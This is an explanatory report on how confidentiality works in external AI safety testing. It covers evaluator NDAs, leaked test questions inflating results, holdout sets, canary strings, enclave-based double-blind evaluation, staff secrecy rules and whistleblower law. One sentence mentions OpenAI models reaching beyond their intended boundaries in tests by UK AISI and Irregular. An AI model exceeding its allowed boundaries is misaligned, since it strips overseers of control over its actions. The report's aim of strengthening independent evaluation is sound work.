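The biosecurity firm has secrets of its own. Its virologists spent months writing the 400 disguised requests, and the test works only as long as no developer trains a model on them. The firm also needs to protect its answer key, scoring code and methods of disguising requests. Some test material is dangerous in itself, because a realistic virology test contains facts about viruses and a realistic hacking test may contain a working attack.

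To run the test, the firm normally has to send all 400 requests to servers that OpenAI controls. In ordinary testing, either the company hands over its model or the evaluator hands over its test, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a post by OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. In practice, the evaluator nearly always hands over its test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test secret.

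### How a leaked test misleads

Suppose OpenAI's servers store the requests, and someone later includes them, paired with refusals, in the training data for the next model. The firm repeats its test in September and the new model refuses all 400. The failure rate has fallen from 15% to zero, but if the model has only learned to recognise those requests, new ones might still succeed 15% of the time. This could happen without any intent to cheat, since a large company can easily lose track of where text came from.

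Leaks make a model look more capable than it is on tests of knowledge. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam, for example, could cause a false alarm. If the leaked answers are hazardous, the model may also have learned something the firm didn't want it to know.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. They also cite a 2026 study that found that leaked questions inflate larger models' scores more. Neither study concerns NDAs or pre-release safety testing, but they show that developers often train on test questions, intentionally or not.

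A developer can also distort a result without seeing any questions, if it knows how the evaluator will score the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from readings such as steering wheel position and speed, then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

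### Whether OpenAI's published terms are mutual

Under the Supplier clause as printed, only the "Supplier" agrees to keep anything secret. Nothing in the clause stops OpenAI from reading the firm's old requests, showing them to a contractor or training on them.

The firm is in a worse position with the 50 requests that the virologists wrote during the engagement. If they are work product, the firm has a duty to OpenAI to keep its own questions secret, but OpenAI has no such duty to the firm.

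The Researcher clause is harder to classify as mutual or one-way. It uses the labels "Disclosing Party" and "Receiving Party", which in a mutual agreement can apply to either side, depending on who hands over the information. It also refers to OpenAI by name when it discusses approval of publications. A drafter who meant OpenAI to be the only Disclosing Party could have used the name throughout, so the labels are weak evidence of a mutual agreement. But one-way forms often use the same labels, and the passage about publications may have been added to a standard form. Only the wording of the duty of secrecy, which is not printed, would settle the question.

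Even if the agreement is mutual, it would protect the two sides unequally. Secrecy for the evaluation firm's requests would end two years after it sent them, unless they were a trade secret. A paid evaluator could argue that its private test qualifies because secrecy makes it valuable, but a donor-funded one might find commercial value harder to show. The exclusion for independent development would also help OpenAI more, because a company with thousands of employees can meet the no-access condition far more easily than a small firm.

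A mutual agreement would also need to define permitted use carefully. If it let OpenAI use the firm's material "to improve safety", OpenAI could argue that this included training the model to refuse those 400 requests. The firm would want OpenAI to fix the underlying weakness without training on the questions that revealed it, but an ordinary confidentiality clause does not distinguish between the two.

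The contract excerpts also do not specify who at OpenAI may read a test, how long OpenAI may keep a copy, or what the evaluator could claim if the test leaked. Other parts of the contracts may cover these points. OpenAI chose the excerpts to explain publication and review, so their lack of a promise to evaluators is only weak evidence that OpenAI makes none.

### The protections that evaluators and developers describe

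OpenAI says it gave GPT-5 testers "zero-data retention where needed". Under such an arrangement, a developer does not store requests or answers after processing them. OpenAI does not explain who decides when this is needed, or whether it refused any tester who asked for it.

Eight months before that statement, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether developers offered zero retention to outside evaluators, or whether anyone could verify that a developer had kept such a promise. OpenAI has since answered the first question for at least some of its testers, but an evaluator still cannot inspect OpenAI's servers to confirm that the requests are gone.

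To protect its tests, UK AISI has also called for guarantees against logging. It wants to agree with companies on how much to tell them, so that they can trust its results and fix problems without learning its full method.

SecureBio has published the most detailed account of how an evaluator protects its tests. It keeps a "holdout" set of tasks that it doesn't share with any outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks and on the rest. Suppose the biosecurity firm had likewise kept back 100 of its 400 requests. If OpenAI's next model gave useful answers to 3 of the 300 that OpenAI had seen and 15 of the 100 that it hadn't, the firm would have good reason to suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on the 300.

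SecureBio also adds canary strings to its tests. These are runs of characters that nobody would type by chance, so finding one online is a sign that a test has leaked. For private tests outside the holdout set, SecureBio withholds the solutions and scoring information from companies. It reports only overall scores, so a developer can't pick out individual tasks and train for them.

SecureBio bars companies from training on any part of its tests and refers to "contractual arrangements" with them. This is the best public evidence that some developers owe an evaluator something in return. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI has presumably accepted the ban on training, though none of its printed excerpts mentions one.

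SecureBio says its procedures would guard against harmful misuse even if a company broke the contract, and it reserves the right to change or refuse a test when the protections are too weak. It does not explain how it keeps holdout tasks from a developer while running them on that developer's servers. Zero retention would help, because without it the developer would have the questions, though it would still have to work out the answers.

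Other test makers avoid the problem by withholding their best questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the risk of exposure is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully private one. That kept the private questions safe, but nobody learned how o3 would have done on them.

All these contractual protections depend on the developer keeping its promise and on its systems working as intended. The evaluator can sue over a breach only if it finds out about it, and the proof would probably be in the developer's confidential training data. A technical barrier that made the evaluator's requests unreadable to the developer would make an accidental leak much less likely and leave the evaluator with less to prove.

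### Testing a Gemini model in secure hardware

Google DeepMind and several partners tried such a barrier in the summer of 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the results on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. They write that contracts and zero-logging arrangements had "long kept external test prompts confidential", but call adding cryptographic safeguards a major step forward.

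Two evaluators separately tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and the second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and MLCommons' data providers had written them under their own strict nondisclosure terms. Singapore's institute used its own private set of prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

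Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The technical report by Trask and colleagues describes the general procedure:

1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and the code that administers the test.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
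3. The enclave produces a fingerprint of all the software running on it and signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects. This check is known as attestation.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise on.
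5. Each side uploads its real material and code in encrypted form. It may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it. Software checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test, gives the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

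The sixth step deals with a problem that encryption alone can't solve. An enclave protects its users from the computer's owner, but here two users who distrust each other share it, and each brings code that the other can't fully read. Google's code could in principle copy the prompts and send them to Google. The agreed list is meant to prevent this by limiting the code to operations such as adding and multiplying, which can't send a message.

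If everything works as designed, the evaluators never see Gemini's weights, and Google never sees the prompts or the model's replies. In AVERI's test, its own staff decrypted and graded the replies.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that kept less secret. UK AISI and Anthropic ran a biology test in an enclave, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. OpenMined, which supplied the software for both projects, says the 2024 trial used only public material, namely GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) and part of a public biology dataset. A leak would have harmed neither side, so the trial showed that the method could run, but not that organisations would trust it with real secrets.

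| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the evaluator can see | What protects the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's servers | The prompts and the replies | The replies, plus any extra access the developer grants | Any promise the developer has made |
| Handing over the weights | Nothing, unless the evaluator shares it | The whole model | The evaluator's own security |
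| UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | The evaluation code, but not the questions | The model's architecture, but not its weights | The enclave |
| The Gemini pilot, 2026 | Neither the prompts nor the replies | The replies, but not the weights | The enclave, and trust in some of Google's code and services |

### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The pilot did not fully follow its design at the sixth step. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's proprietary code remained. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or check all of it against the list. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and accepted it.

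AVERI also relied on Google for the attestation, since Google's services both signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders can't rebuild Google's exact version to confirm that the fingerprint matches, because the build process uses private signing keys.

Enclaves are usually safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against the user. Here Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, so the company with the most to gain from seeing the prompts ran the machine. Isaac and colleagues say flatly that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports a weaker claim, that to see them Google would have had to subvert its own system deliberately or make an unusual mistake. That is still much better protection than a promise not to keep logs, particularly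 against accidents.

The model was also easy to test this way. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025, more than a year before the announcement, so the pilot did not have to keep a launch secret. The model is small enough to run on one graphics processor. The largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues describe encrypted clusters of processors as future work.

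According to the technical report, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing overhead and took far more effort. The report puts the slowdown at under 5%, based on earlier measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA. Even with the enclave, the parties needed a contract to agree on what each side would submit and who would receive the results.

An enclave protects the evaluator's test but not its right to publish. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work. The public learned how the method works but not how safe the model is.

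### The case for secrecy on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside testing can't be fully effective unless both sides can keep their secrets. They define the problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private, and *R* the information that it needs from the other. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

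*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In the biosecurity firm's case, the first overlap might contain the version of the model without safeguards, which the firm needs and OpenAI guards closely. The second is less obvious, because OpenAI doesn't need the firm's questions. It does need assurance that the firm is staying within the agreed limits and protecting its access, and the easiest way to get it is to watch everything the firm does, which reveals the questions.

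Most proposals for secure testing deal only with the first overlap, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Several protect the model by having the developer approve or observe every step of the audit. The paper attributes this narrow focus partly to bargaining power, since developers agree to testing voluntarily and can walk away from an evaluator that asks for too much. It adds that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and leave the developer's model poorly protected.

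Their argument is strongest for fixed sets of questions, which lose their value once they leak. It applies less to work like METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where the evaluators mostly read the developer's records and had no test questions to protect.

A neutral intermediary could also solve the problem without special hardware, by seeing everything and telling each side only what that side needed to know. But developers would have to give up some control, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary. It would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold both sides' secrets.

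Keeping an evaluator's test secret also prevents outsiders from spotting badly written questions or biased scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues find this objection compelling. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields. Accreditation would show that an evaluator is generally competent, but it would not catch mistakes in a particular test.

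A developer may also know best how to test its own model. After reading ARC's report on one of its models, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide most of that help by telling evaluators more about the model. OpenAI's report of a bug to METR in November 2025 supports their argument, since OpenAI could warn of a fault in its own system without knowing METR's questions.

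Secrecy also makes it harder to supervise the evaluator. If OpenAI keeps no record of what the firm sends, it can't tell whether one of the virologists is misusing a model that lacks safeguards. Records would also help explain accidents, such as when OpenAI's models reached beyond their intended boundaries in tests by UK AISI and Irregular. As a compromise, the two sides could store encrypted logs that neither could open alone, and agree in advance on what would justify opening them.

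A developer can't easily fix a weakness it isn't allowed to see, and this is the hardest drawback of secrecy to avoid. If the biosecurity firm tells OpenAI only that the failure rate is 15%, OpenAI knows that its filter fails but not on which requests. The firm could share 30 of the 60 requests that worked and keep the other 30 for a second test. If OpenAI then fixed the general weakness, most of the withheld 30 should fail too. But the firm could no longer use the shared 30 for testing, and its virologists would have to write new ones before the next model arrived.

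## How the terms reach individual staff

The virologists who would write those new requests have not promised OpenAI anything, because their employer signed the NDA and a contract normally binds only those who agree to it. The employer has to pass the duty of confidentiality on to them, usually through a clause in each employment contract and internal rules about who may see what. If OpenAI had recruited the two virologists as individual experts, each would probably have signed an NDA personally.

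The difference matters most after a leak. Suppose one of the virologists describes OpenAI's biological filter to a friend at a rival company. OpenAI can bring a contract claim against the firm, and the firm can discipline or sue her under her employment contract. If she had signed the NDA personally, OpenAI could bring that claim against her, and she might have to pay any damages herself.

Trade-secret law also applies to people who have signed nothing. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* makes it a federal crime to steal a trade secret or pass one on without permission, and offenders can face up to ten years in prison. The prosecution must show that the person intended someone other than the owner to profit, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A virologist who sold the filter's design to a rival might well meet that test, but one who let a detail slip over dinner would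 not.

### What OpenAI's excerpts ask of the organisation

The Supplier clause in OpenAI's excerpts requires the evaluating firm to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect Confidential Information, including "implementing and enforcing procedures" to reduce the chance of unauthorised use or disclosure. The firm can choose its own procedures, but a policy that nobody follows would not satisfy the clause.

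The clause also forbids the firm to disclose Confidential Information "to others". It makes no express exception for the firm's own staff, but a court would almost certainly read one in, because the firm could not run the test without them. It is less clear whether that exception would cover a freelance statistician hired to analyse the results. Many NDAs avoid this uncertainty by listing who may receive the information, typically employees and advisers who need it and have accepted similar duties. OpenAI's terms include no such list, so a firm that wants to use a subcontractor would be wise to get written permission first.

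The excerpts mention individual staff mainly in the exclusions. Under the Supplier clause, leaked information counts as public only if neither the firm nor its "representative or agent" was at fault. The Researcher clause extends this to affiliates, consultants and employees. So if one of the virologists leaks the 15% failure rate and a newspaper prints it, her employer still could not discuss the figure, though another evaluator with the same contract could.

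The excerpts OpenAI published do not settle whether a former employee still counts as the evaluation firm's agent, so it is unclear what happens if an employee resigns and then talks to a newspaper. The firm could reasonably argue that it was not at fault if it had closed her accounts and reminded her in writing of what she had to keep secret. Nothing in the excerpts requires staff to sign anything themselves or makes them personally liable to OpenAI, although clauses that OpenAI left out may do either.

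### METR's confidentiality policy

METR has published an unusually detailed account of how it turns such duties into daily rules, current as of 17 February 2026. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which only certain people inside METR may see. The levels apply to developers' secrets and also to METR's funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies.

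The strictest limits apply to unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know what the model can do, when the evaluation will take place or which developer supplied the model. Nobody else at METR can query the model or read its answers. METR also makes a separate, secret copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation, because changes to the shared code could reveal the evaluation.

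Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its developer is called "playful-panda lab". Staff use these names even in private conversations between people on the same project who all know which model is meant. This makes using the codename a habit. Someone who uses the real name in private is more likely to use it in a corridor.

New METR staff have background and reference checks, then one-to-one training in which a colleague plays someone asking awkward questions. The policy gives them standard replies. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong in each. It also thanks staff in front of colleagues for handling secrets carefully, and encourages them to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. An employee who expected punishment for a careless remark might hide it, and METR could not then limit the damage.

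The policy also requires staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information and to make clear that they have done so. They may say that one company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one model better than another at a general set of tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements such as "no lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task".

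That rule prevents staff from revealing information through a change in what they say publicly. Suppose a METR researcher has been telling reporters that no company's model can do a certain task, and then sees an unreleased model do it. Repeating the statement would now mislead people, but if she stops, a careful listener may guess why. She can avoid this problem only by never making such statements. The drawback is that the people who know most about the latest models have to be among the most guarded in public debate about them.

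METR gives a similar warning about prediction markets, websites where people forecast or bet on events. A researcher who knows an unreleased model's score could make money by betting on it, and her bets would reveal some of what she knew by moving the odds. METR lists this as an easy mistake to make, along with holding sensitive conversations in rooms with poor soundproofing.

METR has not published its NDAs, so outsiders can't tell which of these rules a developer demanded. OpenAI's published wording is a rough guide to which rules such a contract may require and which METR probably chose.

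| METR's practice | Would OpenAI's published wording require it? |
|---|---|
| Only the project team sees an unreleased model's answers | Probably something like it, as a procedure to limit disclosure, but the wording does not specify who may have access |
| Animal codenames | No |
| Mock questioning and a log of slips | No, though both would help to show that METR enforces its procedures |
| No comments on companies based on non-public information | Yes, for anything METR learned about OpenAI through its work, unless OpenAI gives permission |
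| No sweeping comparisons of companies | No, if the speaker relies only on public information |
| Caution about prediction markets | Partly. A bet based on Confidential Information would break the ban on other uses, but the wording does not forbid other bets |

METR's strictest rule, which limits each project to a few people, helps it keep its promises and may also help it show independent development under the Researcher clause. That clause requires independent development to be done by people who had no access to the confidential information. Many of METR's staff could meet this condition, and its access records would help to prove it.

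But limiting access also means that fewer people can check the work. A METR statistician outside the project can't read the transcripts and point out that the team has misread them. METR can partly make up for this because most of its methods and infrastructure are open to other staff, who can criticise a test before anyone runs it on a secret model.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the policy works. METR has not said how many slips its log contains. It reports that its security measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines whether an organisation has suitable controls at a particular date. A Type II audit would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, but either type would reveal little about what staff say at social events.

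### People who sign for themselves

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is the clearest public example of individuals taking on confidentiality duties directly. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI (2023) invited experts in fields from chemistry to child safety to join the network and said it would pay them for each project. Some might work only five to ten hours a year.

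OpenAI told applicants that joining the network would not in itself stop them from publishing research or taking other work. The restrictions would come from individual projects, which members would carry out under an NDA. It warned that projects were often subject to such agreements or might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". A chemist who spent one afternoon working on a model could therefore be bound to secrecy for longer than someone who signed the Researcher clause, which ends most duties after two years. "Indefinite" may only mean that OpenAI had not fixed an end date, but a chemist planning a paper would still not know when they could publish.

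OpenAI also noted that it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, but the call for applicants did not promise members the right to publish findings themselves.

The call closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI may have changed its terms since. No member appears to have published the agreement. OpenAI's printed Researcher clause might come from a similar contract, since "Researcher" suggests an individual. But the clause also refers to the recipient's employees and directors, which fits an organisation better.

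An expert who signs a nondisclosure agreement individually lacks most of the support METR gives its staff. For example, a virology professor who joins a project needs OpenAI's permission to ask a colleague whether a model's answer is really dangerous, or to give tedious work to a graduate student. She also has to decide for herself what to say if a student asks why she has become so interested in AI.

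The network also encouraged members to discuss "general red teaming practices and findings" with each other between projects. Before doing so, two members who had worked on different models would need to know whether their NDAs treated a fellow member as an outsider. Organisations have the same problem when staff from two evaluators meet at a conference, but they can write a policy about it in advance.

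### After someone leaves

A virologist who leaves the firm will still remember how OpenAI's filter works. If she personally signed an NDA with OpenAI, it still applies when she changes jobs. If only the firm signed, her duty of confidentiality depends mainly on her employment contract, along with trade-secret law.

The firm therefore needs each employee's promise to last at least as long as its own promise to OpenAI. If an employee's duty ended when they left but the firm's continued for years, the firm would be responsible for a secret held by someone it could no longer control. An evaluator that signed the Supplier clause, which has no stated time limit, would have to ask its staff for an equally open-ended promise.

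METR closes accounts when staff leave and periodically checks that it has not missed any. This cuts off their access to files but does not stop them from disclosing what they remember, and METR's published account does not cover what departing staff promise about confidentiality. Developers are more explicit about their own staff. In a statement on its policy for raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still forbid former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

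The most awkward case is a virologist who goes to work on biological safeguards at another developer. Even if she never mentions OpenAI, she may avoid an approach because she saw it fail there. Her new employer would then benefit from OpenAI's information, but OpenAI would find this very hard to prove.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a "cooling-off period" during which an evaluator could not join a developer they had assessed or one of its competitors. It cites similar rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. The paper is about evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, but the idea would apply to anyone who had seen a developer's secrets.

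A waiting period gives secrets time to become outdated, and it makes an evaluator less likely to soften a report in the hope of a job offer. The second effect matters more for the public, because an NDA doesn't address that incentive. A virologist can keep all of OpenAI's secrets and still write a lenient report because she would like to work there.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that waiting periods restrict careers and could make it harder to recruit evaluators. Few people have the right skills, and many of them have already worked for a developer, so the paper rejects a blanket ban on people with past connections and relies more on declaring conflicts of interest. Waiting periods may also be hard to enforce. The rules for bank examiners and auditors are in statutes, whereas an AI evaluator's waiting period would for now be a contract term. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are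 based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working in their profession.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

People who move from developers to evaluators can still be bound by agreements with their former employers. Until 2024, some former OpenAI employees were bound by agreements not to disparage the company. Unlike an NDA, a non-disparagement agreement can prohibit criticism based entirely on public facts.

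In May 2024, Vox revealed an OpenAI exit agreement that barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all the equity they had earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI confirmed on 23 May that it would remove the clauses from its exit paperwork. It would also release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception presumably covers people whom OpenAI had promised not to disparage in return. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress it had caused. In a statement reported by Quartz, the company said it had never taken away anyone's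 vested equity and never would.

The releases were uneven. Former employees quoted their emails in comments on a forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one email, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while in another it lifted only the bans on disparagement and on recruiting its staff. One former employee wanted to announce being released but noticed that the promise to keep the agreement secret might still apply, and got OpenAI's permission to mention it. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, wrote in the same discussion that people who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email but could get a release by asking.

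Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has said that she signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, and that OpenAI later emailed her to say it would release her from the non-disparagement clause. She was unsure of the email's legal status because the agreement required both sides to sign any change. She had always assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She had sold her OpenAI equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work.

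Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but that having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her word and could be trusted with secrets. She thought three other things did more to discourage criticism: ordinary confidentiality agreements, companies' informal power to make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and researchers' wish to seem neutral. This is one person's account, but it fits what METR has said about its need for good relations with developers.

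The post drew attention to at least six former OpenAI employees then working on safety evaluations, but it didn't show that any particular one was still bound. A commenter who had signed one of the agreements doubted that it would matter much, since people in such jobs already avoid attacking companies so they don't look partisan. Others replied that this made the agreements more worrying. When an evaluator does have a reason to speak, readers need to know whether a private agreement is preventing them from doing so.

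The second argument is stronger, although it does not prove that any evaluation suffered. People usually address a conflict of interest by declaring it, which they cannot do if a clause forbids them to mention the agreement. An evaluator could ask every new employee whether they have promised not to criticise a developer, but someone bound by OpenAI's old terms could not have answered yes without breaking them. OpenAI's printed excerpts for outside testers contain no non-disparagement term.

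Former staff had also complained about OpenAI's confidentiality terms. In August 2024, US Senator Grassley wrote to the company about whistleblowers who had told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's NDAs were illegally restrictive (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive wording and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities.

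### The trade-secret notice

US law gives individuals some protection when they report suspected lawbreaking, and requires many confidentiality agreements to tell them so. The rule is in section 1833 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress expanded in 2016. A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret if they do so in one of these ways:

- in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law
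- in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or similar proceeding, which keeps it out of public view

Suppose a virologist at the biosecurity firm believes that OpenAI has lied to a regulator about the model's biological risks. She could give the evidence to the regulator or to her own lawyer, even if it included the design of the filter. The section would not protect her if she gave the same evidence to a newspaper, or if she thought the model was dangerous but did not suspect anyone had broken the law. The latter situation may be more likely for a safety evaluator.

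The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention breach of contract. Under the Supplier clause, a failure rate can be confidential without being a trade secret, so a person who reported it could not rely on the section's literal wording if OpenAI or her employer sued her for breach of contract. A court might well refuse to punish someone for reporting a crime, but it would need other legal grounds.

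An employer must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information and was signed or updated after the 2016 law took effect. The contract can instead refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. The duty extends to consultants and independent contractors, as the law firm Cooley (2016) explained.

In the example, the firm owes the notice to its virologists, and OpenAI would owe it to an expert whom it hired directly as an individual. OpenAI probably does not owe it to the firm, because the statute extends "employee" to a contractor or consultant only if that contractor or consultant is an "individual". OpenAI's printed excerpts contain no notice, but they are incomplete, so this is not evidence of a breach.

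An employer that leaves out the notice can still sue for its actual losses, but it can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from the person it failed to inform. The immunity does not depend on the notice, so a virologist whose contract omits the notice has the same protection, though she may not know about it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* may give evaluators' staff further protection. The policy, which OpenAI (2026) published in January, covers employees, agents and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". Read literally, that includes both a panel expert and the firm's virologists. They may report concerns to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. The policy's broad definition of retaliation includes reducing someone's responsibilities.

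An evaluator would still be unwise to rely on the policy without asking OpenAI whether it applies to them. It seems to be written mainly for employees, and the printed excerpts of OpenAI's contracts do not mention it. Retaliation against an outside tester would also be hard to prove, because OpenAI can simply choose someone else for the next model. The biosecurity firm could ask OpenAI to confirm in the NDA that the policy applies to the firm's staff, and then tell the virologists.

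## Government agreements, laws and standards that limit secrecy

An NDA cannot stop a court from ordering an evaluator to hand over documents, so many NDAs set out what should happen if one does. In OpenAI's excerpts, the Researcher clause allows the evaluator to make "disclosures required by law or court order", but the evaluator must make diligent and reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure, try to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order (which restricts who may see the evidence), and let the party that supplied the information, normally OpenAI, take part in the proceeding.

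If someone sues OpenAI over harm they blame on its model, and their lawyers subpoena the biosecurity firm's March results, the firm would have to tell OpenAI so that OpenAI could take part. The firm would also have to argue for a narrower request, perhaps for the 15% figure without the transcripts, and ask the judge to keep sensitive pages out of the public file. If the judge rejects these arguments and orders the firm to produce everything, it can do so without breaking the contract. The printed text does not settle who pays the firm's lawyers.

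The exception covers only disclosures the law requires. It would cover a response to a subpoena from a congressional committee, but not a response to a letter asking for information, like the one Senator Grassley sent OpenAI in 2024. It also would not let the firm volunteer its results to a regulator, even if it thought the model was dangerous.

OpenAI's right to take part also suits a lawsuit better than a confidential investigation, since investigators may not want the company to know what they have asked for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, suggests that evaluators notify the developer "where legally permitted". With that wording, an evaluator would not have to choose between following its contract and obeying a secrecy order.

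The Supplier clause, as printed, has no equivalent sentence. A firm that signed it would still have to obey a court order but would have no agreed procedure for doing so, and OpenAI could complain afterwards that the firm had complied too readily.

The possibility of a court order also affects what developers are willing to share, because it can create a legal risk for them even if the evaluator keeps its promises. Charnock and colleagues warn that board minutes, incident reports and unredacted safety reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once an evaluator has them. They cite commentary on a US federal court's order to produce a forensic report on a data breach.

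### Government testing institutes

OpenAI describes its work with the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, separately from the outside assessments whose contracts it excerpted, so the excerpts are poor evidence of what either institute agreed to. A government body might have obtained better terms than a small firm, or accepted stricter ones in return for deeper access.

Developers publish some of UK AISI's findings. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes an external evaluation of monitorability, which is roughly how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by watching it work. Charnock and colleagues credit the evaluation jointly to OpenAI and UK AISI, but that does not show who had final say over the text.

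Scale, a company that supplies training data and also tests models, became the first independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Developers that tested their models with Scale could "choose whether to share the results" with the institute, so even the government needed their consent to see them. Scale argued that this would reduce barriers to voluntary testing, which is probably true, since testing is less risky for a company that can keep a bad result to itself. The arrangement predates the institute's change of name and is not a reliable guide to its current agreements.

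Freedom-of-information laws apply to government institutes but not to private evaluators. Anyone can request records from an American federal agency or a British government department, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information whose disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence. It also exempts information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests, unless the public interest in releasing it is at least as strong as the public interest in withholding it. Both countries also have exemptions for national security.

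These exemptions would probably protect OpenAI's description of its biological filter. They fit a test result less well, as do the standard exclusions in an NDA, and for much the same reason. If government scientists measured the 15% failure rate themselves, they did not, in the ordinary sense, obtain it from OpenAI, although OpenAI could argue that the figure reveals something about the model it lent them. It is also uncertain whether the exemptions cover the agreement itself. A clause on who approves publication is hardly a trade secret, but a department might argue that releasing it would weaken its position in the next negotiation.

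A public body generally cannot use a contract to exempt itself from these laws, though a promise of confidentiality helps to show that the information was confidential. A government institute therefore can't give a developer quite the same assurance of secrecy as the biosecurity firm can. A developer that worries about this may give the institute less information in writing.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default, sharing enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. UK AISI's summary of the piece says evaluators may still withhold some details, such as datasets about chemical, biological or cyber weapons and insights into how to defeat a model's safeguards, because of the risks of misuse and contamination of the test data. Those reasons would justify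 withholding the firm's 400 requests and the model's worst answers, but not the failure rate.

Private evaluators also work for governments. METR has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees the largest AI models, and is partnering with UK AISI, which also funds it. The Supplier clause forbids disclosure "to others" and has no exception for officials. An evaluator that signed it could teach regulators how to test for loss of control but could not tell them what it had found at OpenAI.

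### The EU Code and Illinois SB 315

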